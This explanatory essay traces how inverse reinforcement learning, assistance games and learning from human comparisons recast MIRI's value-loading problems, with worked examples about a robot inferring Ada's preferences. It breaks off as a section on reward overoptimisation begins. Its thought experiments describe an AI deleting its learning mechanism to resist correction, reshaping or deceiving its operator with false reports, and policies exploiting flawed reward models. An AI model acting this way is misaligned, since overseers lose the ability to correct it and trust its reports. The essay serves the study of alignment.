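# How inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games recast the value-loading problem

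## The questions MIRI posed in 2014 and 2015

Value loading is the problem of getting a machine to have the goals its makers intend. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking. Around the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, listed the obstacles it expected anyone working on the problem to face.

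Machine-learning researchers approached much the same problems differently. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from how she behaves. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine play for one shared score, and only the person knows how the scoring works. These tools let researchers prove theorems and run experiments on questions that MIRI had mostly explored through thought experiments. The questions changed in the process, so it takes some care to see which of them each tool is relevant to.

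### Why MIRI thought nobody could write values down by hand

Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it through other human notions, such as enjoyment, only postpones the work. Eventually the definition has to be written in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses.

*The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a MIRI technical report by Nate Soares, argues that a goal simple enough to write down would probably go wrong even if the code were flawless. Soares's main example is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who later acknowledged its flaw. Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then building a powerful system to bring about as much of that emotion as possible. Soares points out that the system would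 score highest by manufacturing huge numbers of animatronic puppets that mimic happy people just well enough to trigger the recogniser.

The system in this story is pursuing the goal it was given, but that goal covers only the number of happy-looking things, not their size or whether they matter morally. The omission is easy to miss because nearly every happy-looking, human-shaped thing anyone has met was a full-sized person. A strong optimiser raises the count, and size and moral worth take whatever values make the count highest. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that an optimiser will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. On this account, adding prohibitions (real humans only, no drugs) does little good, because the system still maximises the count and will take the nearest route that nobody has forbidden.

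Soares gives one real example. An evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This is decent evidence that a search process will exploit features its designers never thought about, but it isn't evidence about human values. For those, Soares assumes, without defending it, a thesis of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that values are complex and fragile, meaning that they have many separate parts and that getting one part wrong could destroy nearly everything worth having.

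MIRI proposed an indirect solution. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but people routinely train programs to do it. In value learning, the machine likewise learns its goals from evidence. This differs from rewarding the machine for good behaviour. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A machine that treats the word as its reward gains by getting the owner to say it more often, even by trickery. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something it can't observe directly but is trying to promote, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

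A training set might give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. It would contain no animatronics, because most people wouldn't think to include any. The simplest rule that fits the data may well be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that learned this rule would again have reason to build animatronics. Yudkowsky's *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) describes the same failure occurring after a delay. At first the AI makes existing people smile, and experiments seem to confirm that the method works. Only when the AI is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology does it cover the universe in tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky conceded that the algorithms of 2015 were too weak to show most of these difficulties, so nobody could test a proposed solution.

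### The open problems

Soares and Benya Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's research agenda, states the difficulties as short formal questions, and Soares's report gives examples of them. Both use the term "operators" for the people whose intentions the system should serve.

The animatronics example raises the problem of ambiguity identification, which is how a system, given training data and a model of the world, can find the dimensions along which the data carry no information and then query the operators about them. The same problem appears in an old parable about a tank detector that learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The system must also judge which gaps matter, since any training set leaves endless things open. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second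 about differences in elevation, and asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside a machine's model of the world, the things that human labels refer to. An ontology here is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world. People give goals in terms of diamonds or friends, but a machine's model may use quite different units, and those units may change as the machine learns more physics. Attaching the labels directly to parts of the model is brittle because those parts may disappear in the next version. If the labels are attached to observations instead, the machine must first work out which objects in the world produced those observations. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that multi-level world-models would help. Such models describe one scene at several levels at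 once (atoms, objects, people), so a label could attach at the right one. How to build them from raw sense data was itself one of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems.

A system that knew a lot about people might not need to ask about brains, because it could work out for itself that people care more about brains than about breezes. Operator modelling builds on this idea. One part of the machine's world-model represents the operator, and the machine extracts the operator's preferences from that part and rates outcomes accordingly. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" architecture. The agenda sets two conditions on it. It must be possible to read preferences off the model, and the model must be able to become arbitrarily accurate, to the point of representing the operator as one physical piece of a larger world. These conditions are hard to meet together. Preferences are easy to locate in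 a crude model of a person as a maximiser of some quantity, but there is no obvious place to look for them in a model of her as cells and atoms. A worse problem is that a machine whose ratings depend on what the operator wants may score well by changing her into someone easier to please. Forbidding all influence on the operator doesn't solve this, because every clarifying question influences her a little.

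Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do or want, and the agenda classes it as a philosophical problem. An operator may want the machine to do what she would want if she had more knowledge and more time to think, which she cannot simply report. Bostrom suggested having the machine predict where her reflection would lead. Soares warned that a powerful search for arguments that would change her mind may turn up some that are invalid but extremely persuasive. Showing her one of these to ask whether it is valid would make her answer unreliable.

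The last item is corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. Soares illustrates the problem with a machine that is still learning and currently rates a world full of animatronics very highly. Its world-model predicts that more training data will lower that rating, and that fewer animatronics will exist as a result. The machine can also delete its own learning mechanism. If it chooses actions based only on its current ratings, it may do so, because nothing in the design makes the learning itself valuable.

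Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies this case, in which a learner's existing values give it a motive to steer what it learns next. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over possible goals, but adds that nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that sort. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful about uncertainty as a remedy. They argued that an agent unsure of its values can learn from people, but still has an incentive to protect the framework in which it represents its uncertainty, even if that framework needs fixing. They recommended work on toy versions of the problem, chiefly the shutdown problem, which is about a machine with an off button.

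### Inverse reinforcement learning, and the gap between knowing and pursuing

Both MIRI papers cited Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning and called the approach "a good start". They objected that existing versions described what the operator wants in terms of observations. In Soares's counterexample, the operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the observations that come with the betrayal, but most people would not prefer the betrayal if they could see what had happened. A learner therefore needs preferences over states of the world, which leads back to the problem of ontology identification.

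MIRI held that even a machine that understood perfectly what its operators intended could pursue something else, so someone would also have to build it to be motivated by that understanding. Much of the later argument about MIRI's early work concerns this point. Both papers draw an analogy with people, who learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction but did not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

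The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought this was a serious mistake. In a response to Bostrom, reproduced in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20*, Davis argues that any AI able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and that it is then hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult. He suggests telling it to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Yudkowsky argues the other side, starting from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". If a mind ranks a flourishing civilisation above a universe of paperclips, flipping the one comparison that produces the ranking would give a mind with the same picture of reality and the opposite preference. This makes a good case that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show how likely a given way of training is to produce one.

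What MIRI had claimed has since been disputed. Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* grants that MIRI never expected machines to fail to understand human values. But Barnett distinguishes both understanding values and caring about them from specifying them, which means having a function that people can openly consult to learn how good an outcome is. On Barnett's reading, MIRI had expected specifying to be hard as well as caring. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that its point had always been how much information it takes to make a machine want the right thing, not what a machine could understand. The agenda contains both worries. It calls writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", and it says separately that the system must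 somehow be made to pursue them.

### The machine learning needed to follow the rest

A robot makes Ada's morning drink. She values tea at 2 and coffee at 1. The kitchen has plenty of coffee but no tea. The robot can spend a morning going to the shop for tea. If it does, Ada gets no drink that day but always has tea afterward.

A state is a way things can be, which here means either there is tea in the house or there isn't. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as serving coffee or going to the shop. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the reward function assigns the numbers (2 for tea, 1 for coffee, 0 for the morning at the shop). When the next state depends only on the present state and action, as it does in this kitchen, the set-up is a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim of reinforcement learning as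 finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

If the mornings never end, that sum can be infinite, so later rewards are usually discounted. A reward n mornings away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, coffee every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Going to the shop first is worth nothing today and 2 on every later morning, for a discounted total of 18, so the robot should go. With γ = 0.4, the totals are about 1.7 for coffee and 1.3 for the shop, so the robot should stay at home. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of discounting, in which there is a constant chance of 1 − γ at every step that rewards stop for good.

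Now suppose the robot gets Ada's tastes backwards and infers that coffee is her favourite. It will serve coffee forever. Under her true reward function, that policy is worth 10 (again with γ = 0.9), while the best policy is worth 18. The difference of 8 is the regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

To find out what she likes, the robot can watch Ada order in a café that serves both drinks. It starts with two hypotheses and gives each a probability of one half: either tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, or the other way round. Before an order can tell it anything, the robot needs a human model, an assumed rule that links a person's reward function to what she does. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe as the standard model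 of human decision-making in this field. It makes the probability of choosing an option a grow exponentially with that option's reward r(a):

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / [sum of exp(β · r(b)) over every available option b]

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If tea is Ada's favourite and β = 1, she orders tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent. At β = 0 she chooses at random, at β = 3 she orders tea about 95 per cent of the time, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she orders coffee approaches zero. When a choice has later consequences, as the trip to the shop does, the formula replaces the immediate reward with the expected total reward that follows from each action. *Human irrationality* (2021) sets out this version.

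The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to Ada's actual order, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, one cup of tea raises the probability that she prefers tea from 50 to 73 per cent, and a second raises it to 88. If she then orders a coffee, it drops back to 73. With β = 3, the first cup alone would have raised it to 95 per cent, so the assumption about Ada's reliability determines how much each order counts. A robot that uses these probabilities in its decisions, rather than settling on one reward function, works under reward uncertainty.

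*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann rule from the idea of someone who settles for a good enough result. The rule follows if we fix how well that person does on average and assume as little as possible about them otherwise. It has known weaknesses. Only the product of β and the difference in rewards matters, so a fairly careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can make the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers cannot estimate β from choices unless they already know some reward function to calibrate against. A fixed β also treats every mistake as random noise, but Horter and colleagues object that people's mistakes often lean in one direction.

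MIRI itself began restating its questions in these terms. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) connects ambiguity identification to Bayesian classifiers, which track their own uncertainty, and to active learning, in which a program requests the labels that would best separate the hypotheses that remain plausible. The other questions also had counterparts, though some were much looser.

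| MIRI's question | In plain words | Machine-learning notion that later took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | What do the training data leave open, and which gaps are worth a question? | Active learning, uncertainty estimates, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Ontology identification and multi-level world-models | What in the machine's own model do human labels refer to? | The features that a learned reward function depends on |
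| Operator modelling | How can a machine read preferences off a model of a person? | Inverse reinforcement learning, learning from comparisons, human models |
| Normative uncertainty | What should it do when people do not know what they ought to want? | Models of values that are unknown to their owner, change or conflict |
| Corrigibility of the learner | Why would it let people go on correcting it? | Reward uncertainty and assistance games |
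| Understanding versus pursuing | What makes it act on the intentions it has understood? | Training a system on a learned reward function |

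## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The robot that watched Ada order drinks was already doing inverse reinforcement learning in its simplest form, where she made one choice at a time and each choice affected only which drink she got. Most behaviour, however, comes in sequences of actions. A walk to the bus stop makes sense only because of where the bus goes, so the robot has to work out where Ada was trying to go.

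An IRL algorithm starts from trajectories, which are records of the states a person was in and what she did there. It also uses a model of the environment (how likely each action is to lead to each state) and a human model. It then searches for reward functions under which the human model would have produced the recorded behaviour. Some methods return a single reward function, while others return a set of reward functions or a probability distribution over them.

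How accurate an inferred reward function needs to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who wants a machine to copy a skill does not need the inferred reward function to be the true one, as long as the copying works. The true one does matter to someone who wants to learn a person's actual goals, including anyone who uses IRL for value loading.

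### What optimal behaviour reveals

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper began with the simplest human model, a person who always takes the best available action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate its central result. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows her policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities when she takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect starting from each state. The formula requires that, on average, this total be at least as high in the states her own choice leads to as in those action a would lead to.

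Suppose Ada lives on a road with three places along it: her home, then a park, then a café. Each morning she can stay where she is or walk to a neighbouring place. The robot sees that she walks from home to the park, walks from the park to the café, and stays at the café once she is there. Let h, p and c be what a day in each place is worth to her, and keep γ at 0.9. Under this policy her discounted total is 10c starting from the café, p + 9c from the park, and h + 0.9p + 8.1c from home. Ng and Russell's condition requires these totals to rise, or at least not fall, as she walks along the road, and this reduces to two inequalities:

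c ≥ p and 0.9c + 0.1p ≥ h

Any three numbers that satisfy both fully explain Ada's behaviour, and three zeros satisfy both. If nothing matters to Ada, walking to the café is as good as anything else she could do, and so is every other policy in every other environment. The all-zero reward function therefore explains any behaviour, and we can't rule it out by watching a perfectly rational person, however long we watch.

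Many of the other solutions are more plausible, and they can differ from one another in ways that matter. In both rows of this table the café comes first, but the second choice is different.

| Ada's second choice | Home | Park | Café | Best policy with every path open | Best policy from home or park if the path to the café closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0 | 2 | Walk to the café and stay | Go home and stay |
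| Park | 0 | 1 | 2 | Walk to the café and stay | Go to the park and stay |

With every path open, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour, because the only way to the café is through the park. Then a flood closes the path between the park and the café. If home is Ada's second choice, staying there is worth 10 to her. A robot that had inferred the other reward function would take her to the park for good, which is worth 1, so its regret is 9. It would choose wrongly even though it had seen everything Ada does on that road before the flood and she had made no mistakes.

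Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among them. The rule selects those that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. If we don't allow rewards below zero and keep the penalty small, it puts all the reward on Ada's café and none on home or the park. That is a reasonable guess about why she goes to the café, but it doesn't help the robot decide what to do after the flood. Amin and Singh call such rules heuristics, which seems fair, since nothing in Ada's behaviour supports the choice.

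### Three ways to work with too many answers

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found that a machine can often do well without knowing which reward function is right. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took driving as their example. Drivers trade off speed, distance from other cars, a mild liking for the middle lane and much else, and the two researchers doubted that they could write down the right weights themselves. They assumed that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features φ, with unknown weights w. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature it can expect to collect:

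μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], and the value of π is w · μ(π)

If two policies collect nearly the same features, they have nearly the same value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by as much as possible. It computes the best policy for those weights, keeps it alongside the earlier ones, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far. The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert more than a small lead ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs within ε of the expert on the expert's reward function, even though the algorithm may never find that function.

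This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. On Ada's road, a robot could match the number of days she spends in each place and still have no basis for choosing what to do when the flood comes. The guarantee also weakens if the chosen features leave out something the expert cares about.

Matching features leaves another choice open, because many different mixtures of behaviour collect the same features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the mixture that commits itself to nothing beyond the match, which in technical terms is the one with the greatest entropy. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path the probability

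P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f adds up the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares how much of each feature people actually collected with how much the current weights predict. It raises the weight where people collected more than predicted and lowers it where they collected less.

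Applying the rule to paths instead of single actions changes the probabilities it assigns. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turning. A rule that works action by action gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The path rule gives each route a probability of one third.

They tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. When the algorithm was given only the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the route it rated most likely matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver covered. The route with the shortest expected travel time matched 72.4 per cent, and the action-by-action rule matched about 77 per cent. These results are good evidence that the learned weights predict drivers' routes on familiar roads, but they don't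 show that the weights reflect the drivers' real reasons, since other weights might have predicted the same turns.

A third approach keeps all the explanations and weighs them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who keeps returning to one state, from which chance sometimes carries her to two others. She may like that state, or she may put up with it in the hope of reaching one of the others. Their method repeats the robot's café calculation, with long-run totals in place of the value of a drink:

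P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × the product, over all observed steps, of exp(β · Q(s, a, R)) / Z

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any observations. Q(s, a, R) is the total discounted reward under R for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. Z rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one.

Because this human model allows for mistakes, Ada's hesitation is evidence about her preferences. With β = 1, she sets out from home on about 67 per cent of mornings if her second choice is home, and on about 85 per cent if it is the park. A perfectly rational Ada would set out every morning in both cases.

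Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's selection rule amounts to picking the single most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. They preferred to use the whole distribution. They showed that a machine that has to act without learning anything more minimises its expected loss by planning for the probability-weighted average of the reward functions. If the two rows of Ada's table are equally likely, the average gives home and the park 0.5 each and the café 2. After the flood, the robot is then indifferent between home and the park, which reflects its uncertainty about which row is correct.

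Calculating the distribution over reward functions takes a lot of computation because each candidate has its own best policy. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the computation by moving between similar reward functions and adjusting the policy only when necessary. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler with much simpler steps, which scales better to large problems and also works on continuous ones.

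### Which ambiguities are harmless

Some of the surplus reward functions differ only in how they are written. If Ada values the three places at 1, 0 and 2, then values of 11, 10 and 12 lead her to do the same things in every environment, and so do 10, 0 and 20. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. They also count the all-zero function as a case of it, since no experiment can rule that function out. They suggest not requiring an algorithm to recognise a person who wants nothing, because such a person may behave in any way.

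Ada's second choice involves what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability. The two rows of the table describe different preferences that behaviour on the open road doesn't distinguish, but behaviour in a different environment can.

Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the rewards without changing the behaviour. It assigns any number Υ to each state and adds γΥ(next state) − Υ(present state) to the reward of every move. If Υ is 5 for the park and 0 elsewhere, walking into the park adds 4.5 to Ada's reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. If she leaves the next morning, discounting turns the 5 into 4.5, and the two cancel. If she stays for good, she loses 0.5 every morning, which also adds up to 4.5 after discounting. Whatever she does, the later penalties cancel the bonus, so her best policy stays the same.

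Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how far this kind of freedom goes. They studied a person whose choices follow a version of the Boltzmann rule, with a known noise level λ (larger λ means more random choices). Even if an observer knows exactly how often she takes each action in each state, the reward function could be any of these:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

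Here π(a | s) is how often Ada chooses action a in state s, and v can be any function that gives each state a number. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The frequencies in each state must add up to one, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which leaves n numbers free. Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of separating what a person enjoys now from what she expects to enjoy later. Ada may walk to the park because she likes setting out, or because she expects to enjoy what comes afterwards.

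This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes, when it can do harm if the robot has attached the shaping terms to actions. Suppose the robot has learned that walking out of Ada's front door is worth an extra 4.5, and roadworks then turn the path into a loop back to the door. Ada never reaches the park, so nothing cancels the bonus. The robot would rate a pointless loop 4.5 above a morning at home, although Ada has no such preference.

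Outside knowledge about the form of the reward can remove some of this freedom. If the robot can assume that Ada cares only about where she is, and not about what she does there, most shaping terms are ruled out because they would give staying and walking different rewards in the same place. On her road, the only shaping term left adds the same constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which an observer can recover such rewards from one environment.

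Skalse and Abate extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on where an action leads. Suppose a bus takes Ada to the café on half the days and to the park on the others. Adding 1 to the reward for arriving at the café and subtracting 1 from the reward for arriving at the park leaves the average value of the ride unchanged, so the shift can't be detected from her decision to take the bus. If a new timetable changed the odds of each destination, the shift could affect her decision. A reward function that is good enough for acting in one environment may therefore be useless for predicting behaviour in another, and anyone who plans to use an inferred reward function has to ask which changes in the environment it must handle.

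### Watching the same person in other environments

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can remove all experimental ambiguity. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the person's best and worst, then offers gambles between those two. Ada, at home, can stay there for good or accept a gamble that puts her permanently in the park with probability α and in the café otherwise. If home, park and café are worth 1, 0 and 2 to her, she is indifferent at α = 0.5, which places home halfway between the other two. A binary search finds this point for every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

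Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a real person's world like that. They also tested a weaker experimenter who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter used a single maze, the best result across 100 random mazes and a range of settings still had an error above 5 on its worst square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible worked well, and they proved that this step-by-step method needs only modestly more mazes than the best possible plan.

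Cao and colleagues show that observing a person whose choices are noisy in two environments can be enough to determine her reward function up to an additive constant. This works if the effects of her actions differ sufficiently between the environments, or if she discounts the future at two different known rates. Amin and Singh could not recover the scale of the reward, because a perfect optimiser's behaviour does not reveal how strongly she prefers one thing to another. Cao and colleagues recover it only because they assume the noise level is known. They also warn that when the two environments are too similar, small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

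Observing a person in one environment can sometimes reveal as much about her rewards as observing her in several. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) analysed a noisy person who faces a deadline and whose rewards stay the same from day to day. Her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches and the future counts for less, which helps to separate present rewards from later ones. Ada's road meets the conditions in Cao and colleagues' extension of this result. She can stay at home, and every other place is at most two steps away, so a horizon of three steps is enough in principle. It would not be enough if she had to move every morning, because she would then alternate between the park and the other two places, and an observer could shift rewards from one group to the other without changing anything she does.

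These results depend on facts that an observer may not know. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. In a toy problem with two experts, for every guess about the rates, a different reward function explained the behaviour perfectly. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

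Other ambiguities remain no matter how many experts are observed. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test for whether two experts are enough to identify the reward, and another for whether the result will carry over to a third environment. It also proves a negative result for environments with exogenous variables, which are things the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. Ada may love sunshine, but if she can't bring it about, her choices may not show it. This is harmless if the robot can't affect the weather either. But a machine that could affect things she couldn't would need information about preferences she never had occasion to act on.

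*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a machine that faces a series of tasks chosen by someone else, possibly an adversary. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car, and a person adds her own concerns that stay the same across tasks, such as not boxing in the neighbours. Whenever the machine does significantly worse than she would have, she demonstrates what she wanted. The machine may never identify her reward function, but however many tasks it faces, the number of such mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the loss she is willing to overlook. Because this bound limits only how often the machine goes wrong, it offers little reassurance in a task where one error is irreversible.

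The machine must still act when no further evidence is available. Lazzati and Metelli note that reward functions that explain the same demonstrations may recommend different policies in a new environment, so they propose a criterion for choosing which policy to use. Ramachandran and Amir had earlier addressed much the same question by using the average reward, but their answer depends on the prior.

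This work settles one part of MIRI's question about operator modelling. Inferring the operator's preferences is a well-defined problem once somebody supplies a human model. Her behaviour then determines a set or distribution of reward functions, and researchers know a good deal about how its members can differ and which new environments would narrow it down. This meets the agenda's condition that a machine be able to read preferences off its model of the operator, but only because the human model includes an unknown reward function from the start. MIRI also wanted a model that could become arbitrarily accurate, which IRL does not provide a way to build. Real people are often irrational, and an algorithm that starts from the wrong human model can infer the wrong values however much behaviour it observes.

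## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task, which rules out many tasks. Nobody can demonstrate how a simulated robot with many joints and an inhuman shape should move, but people can often tell good movement from bad. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by showing people pairs of short clips of the machine's own behavior and asking which was better.

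The method trains a reward model and a policy. The reward model is a network that scores every output, and training adjusts it until the differences between its scores predict people's choices. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons. If the network gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

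P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the gap between the scores must be log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If we assumed the raters were twice as noisy, we would set β to ½, and the same choices would imply a gap of about 2.

To fit the network, training minimises a loss that grows when people make choices the network considered unlikely:

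loss = −[sum over all comparisons of log P(the option the person chose)]

For the 100 choices between A and B, with β = 1, the loss comes out like this:

| Score gap between A and B | Predicted share preferring A | Loss over the 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3 |
| 1 | 73% | 58.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 66.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 85.9 |

A single network scores every output, including those that nobody has compared. This makes the method practical, because people don't have to compare every output, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

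A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the network assigns to each moment in it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring clip never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the gap between the scores.

### The 2017 experiments and what followed

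Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true reward function, which the researchers hid from the machine and used only to measure its performance. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They compared clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair.

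On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most games, but it never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function. That took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

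It mattered when the comparisons were made. If they all came from the start of training, the policy later moved on to behaviour that the reward model had never seen anyone rate. In Pong this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on and on. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this. (The reward model was an average of several networks, whose disagreements also helped to choose the clips.)

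This method suits language models because people can recognise a helpful answer without being able to define helpfulness. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, traces the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from the 2017 experiments to OpenAI's instruction-following models of 2022. Training samples far more responses than people could rate, so the reward model scores them instead.

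Researchers have since changed both parts of the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than a frozen reference model is, and trains the policy so that these scores fit the comparisons. Generative reward models keep a separate judge, a language model that writes a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied such judges in creative writing, where programs cannot check answers for correctness as they often can in mathematics or code.

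### How this compares with MIRI's labelled outcomes

MIRI had imagined a system that learns from outcomes labelled with ratings, but Soares left open what an outcome was and what format the data would take. Comparisons give a workable answer, in which an outcome is a clip or a text and a label is a choice between two of them. Nobody has to describe either one formally. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explicitly stated the underlying assumption that machines can learn users' intentions from data accurately enough, and defended it with much the same cat-recognition analogy as MIRI.

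Learning from comparisons removes the need for a formal description of the task and for an expert who can demonstrate it. It still relies on a model of the human, the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats raters as if they all shared one reward function, even when they disagree. Raters also judge only the part of the outcome they can see, so Soares's worry about the friend in hiding still applies.

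This method also differs from MIRI's idea of a value learner, which was supposed to treat people's judgements as evidence about something it couldn't observe. The reward model does treat them that way while it is learning, but the policy only maximises the reward model's score, so it is rewarded for any output that the reward model overrates.

### What happens when a policy pushes the score too far

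Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised against the proxies, and used the gold model to check the results.

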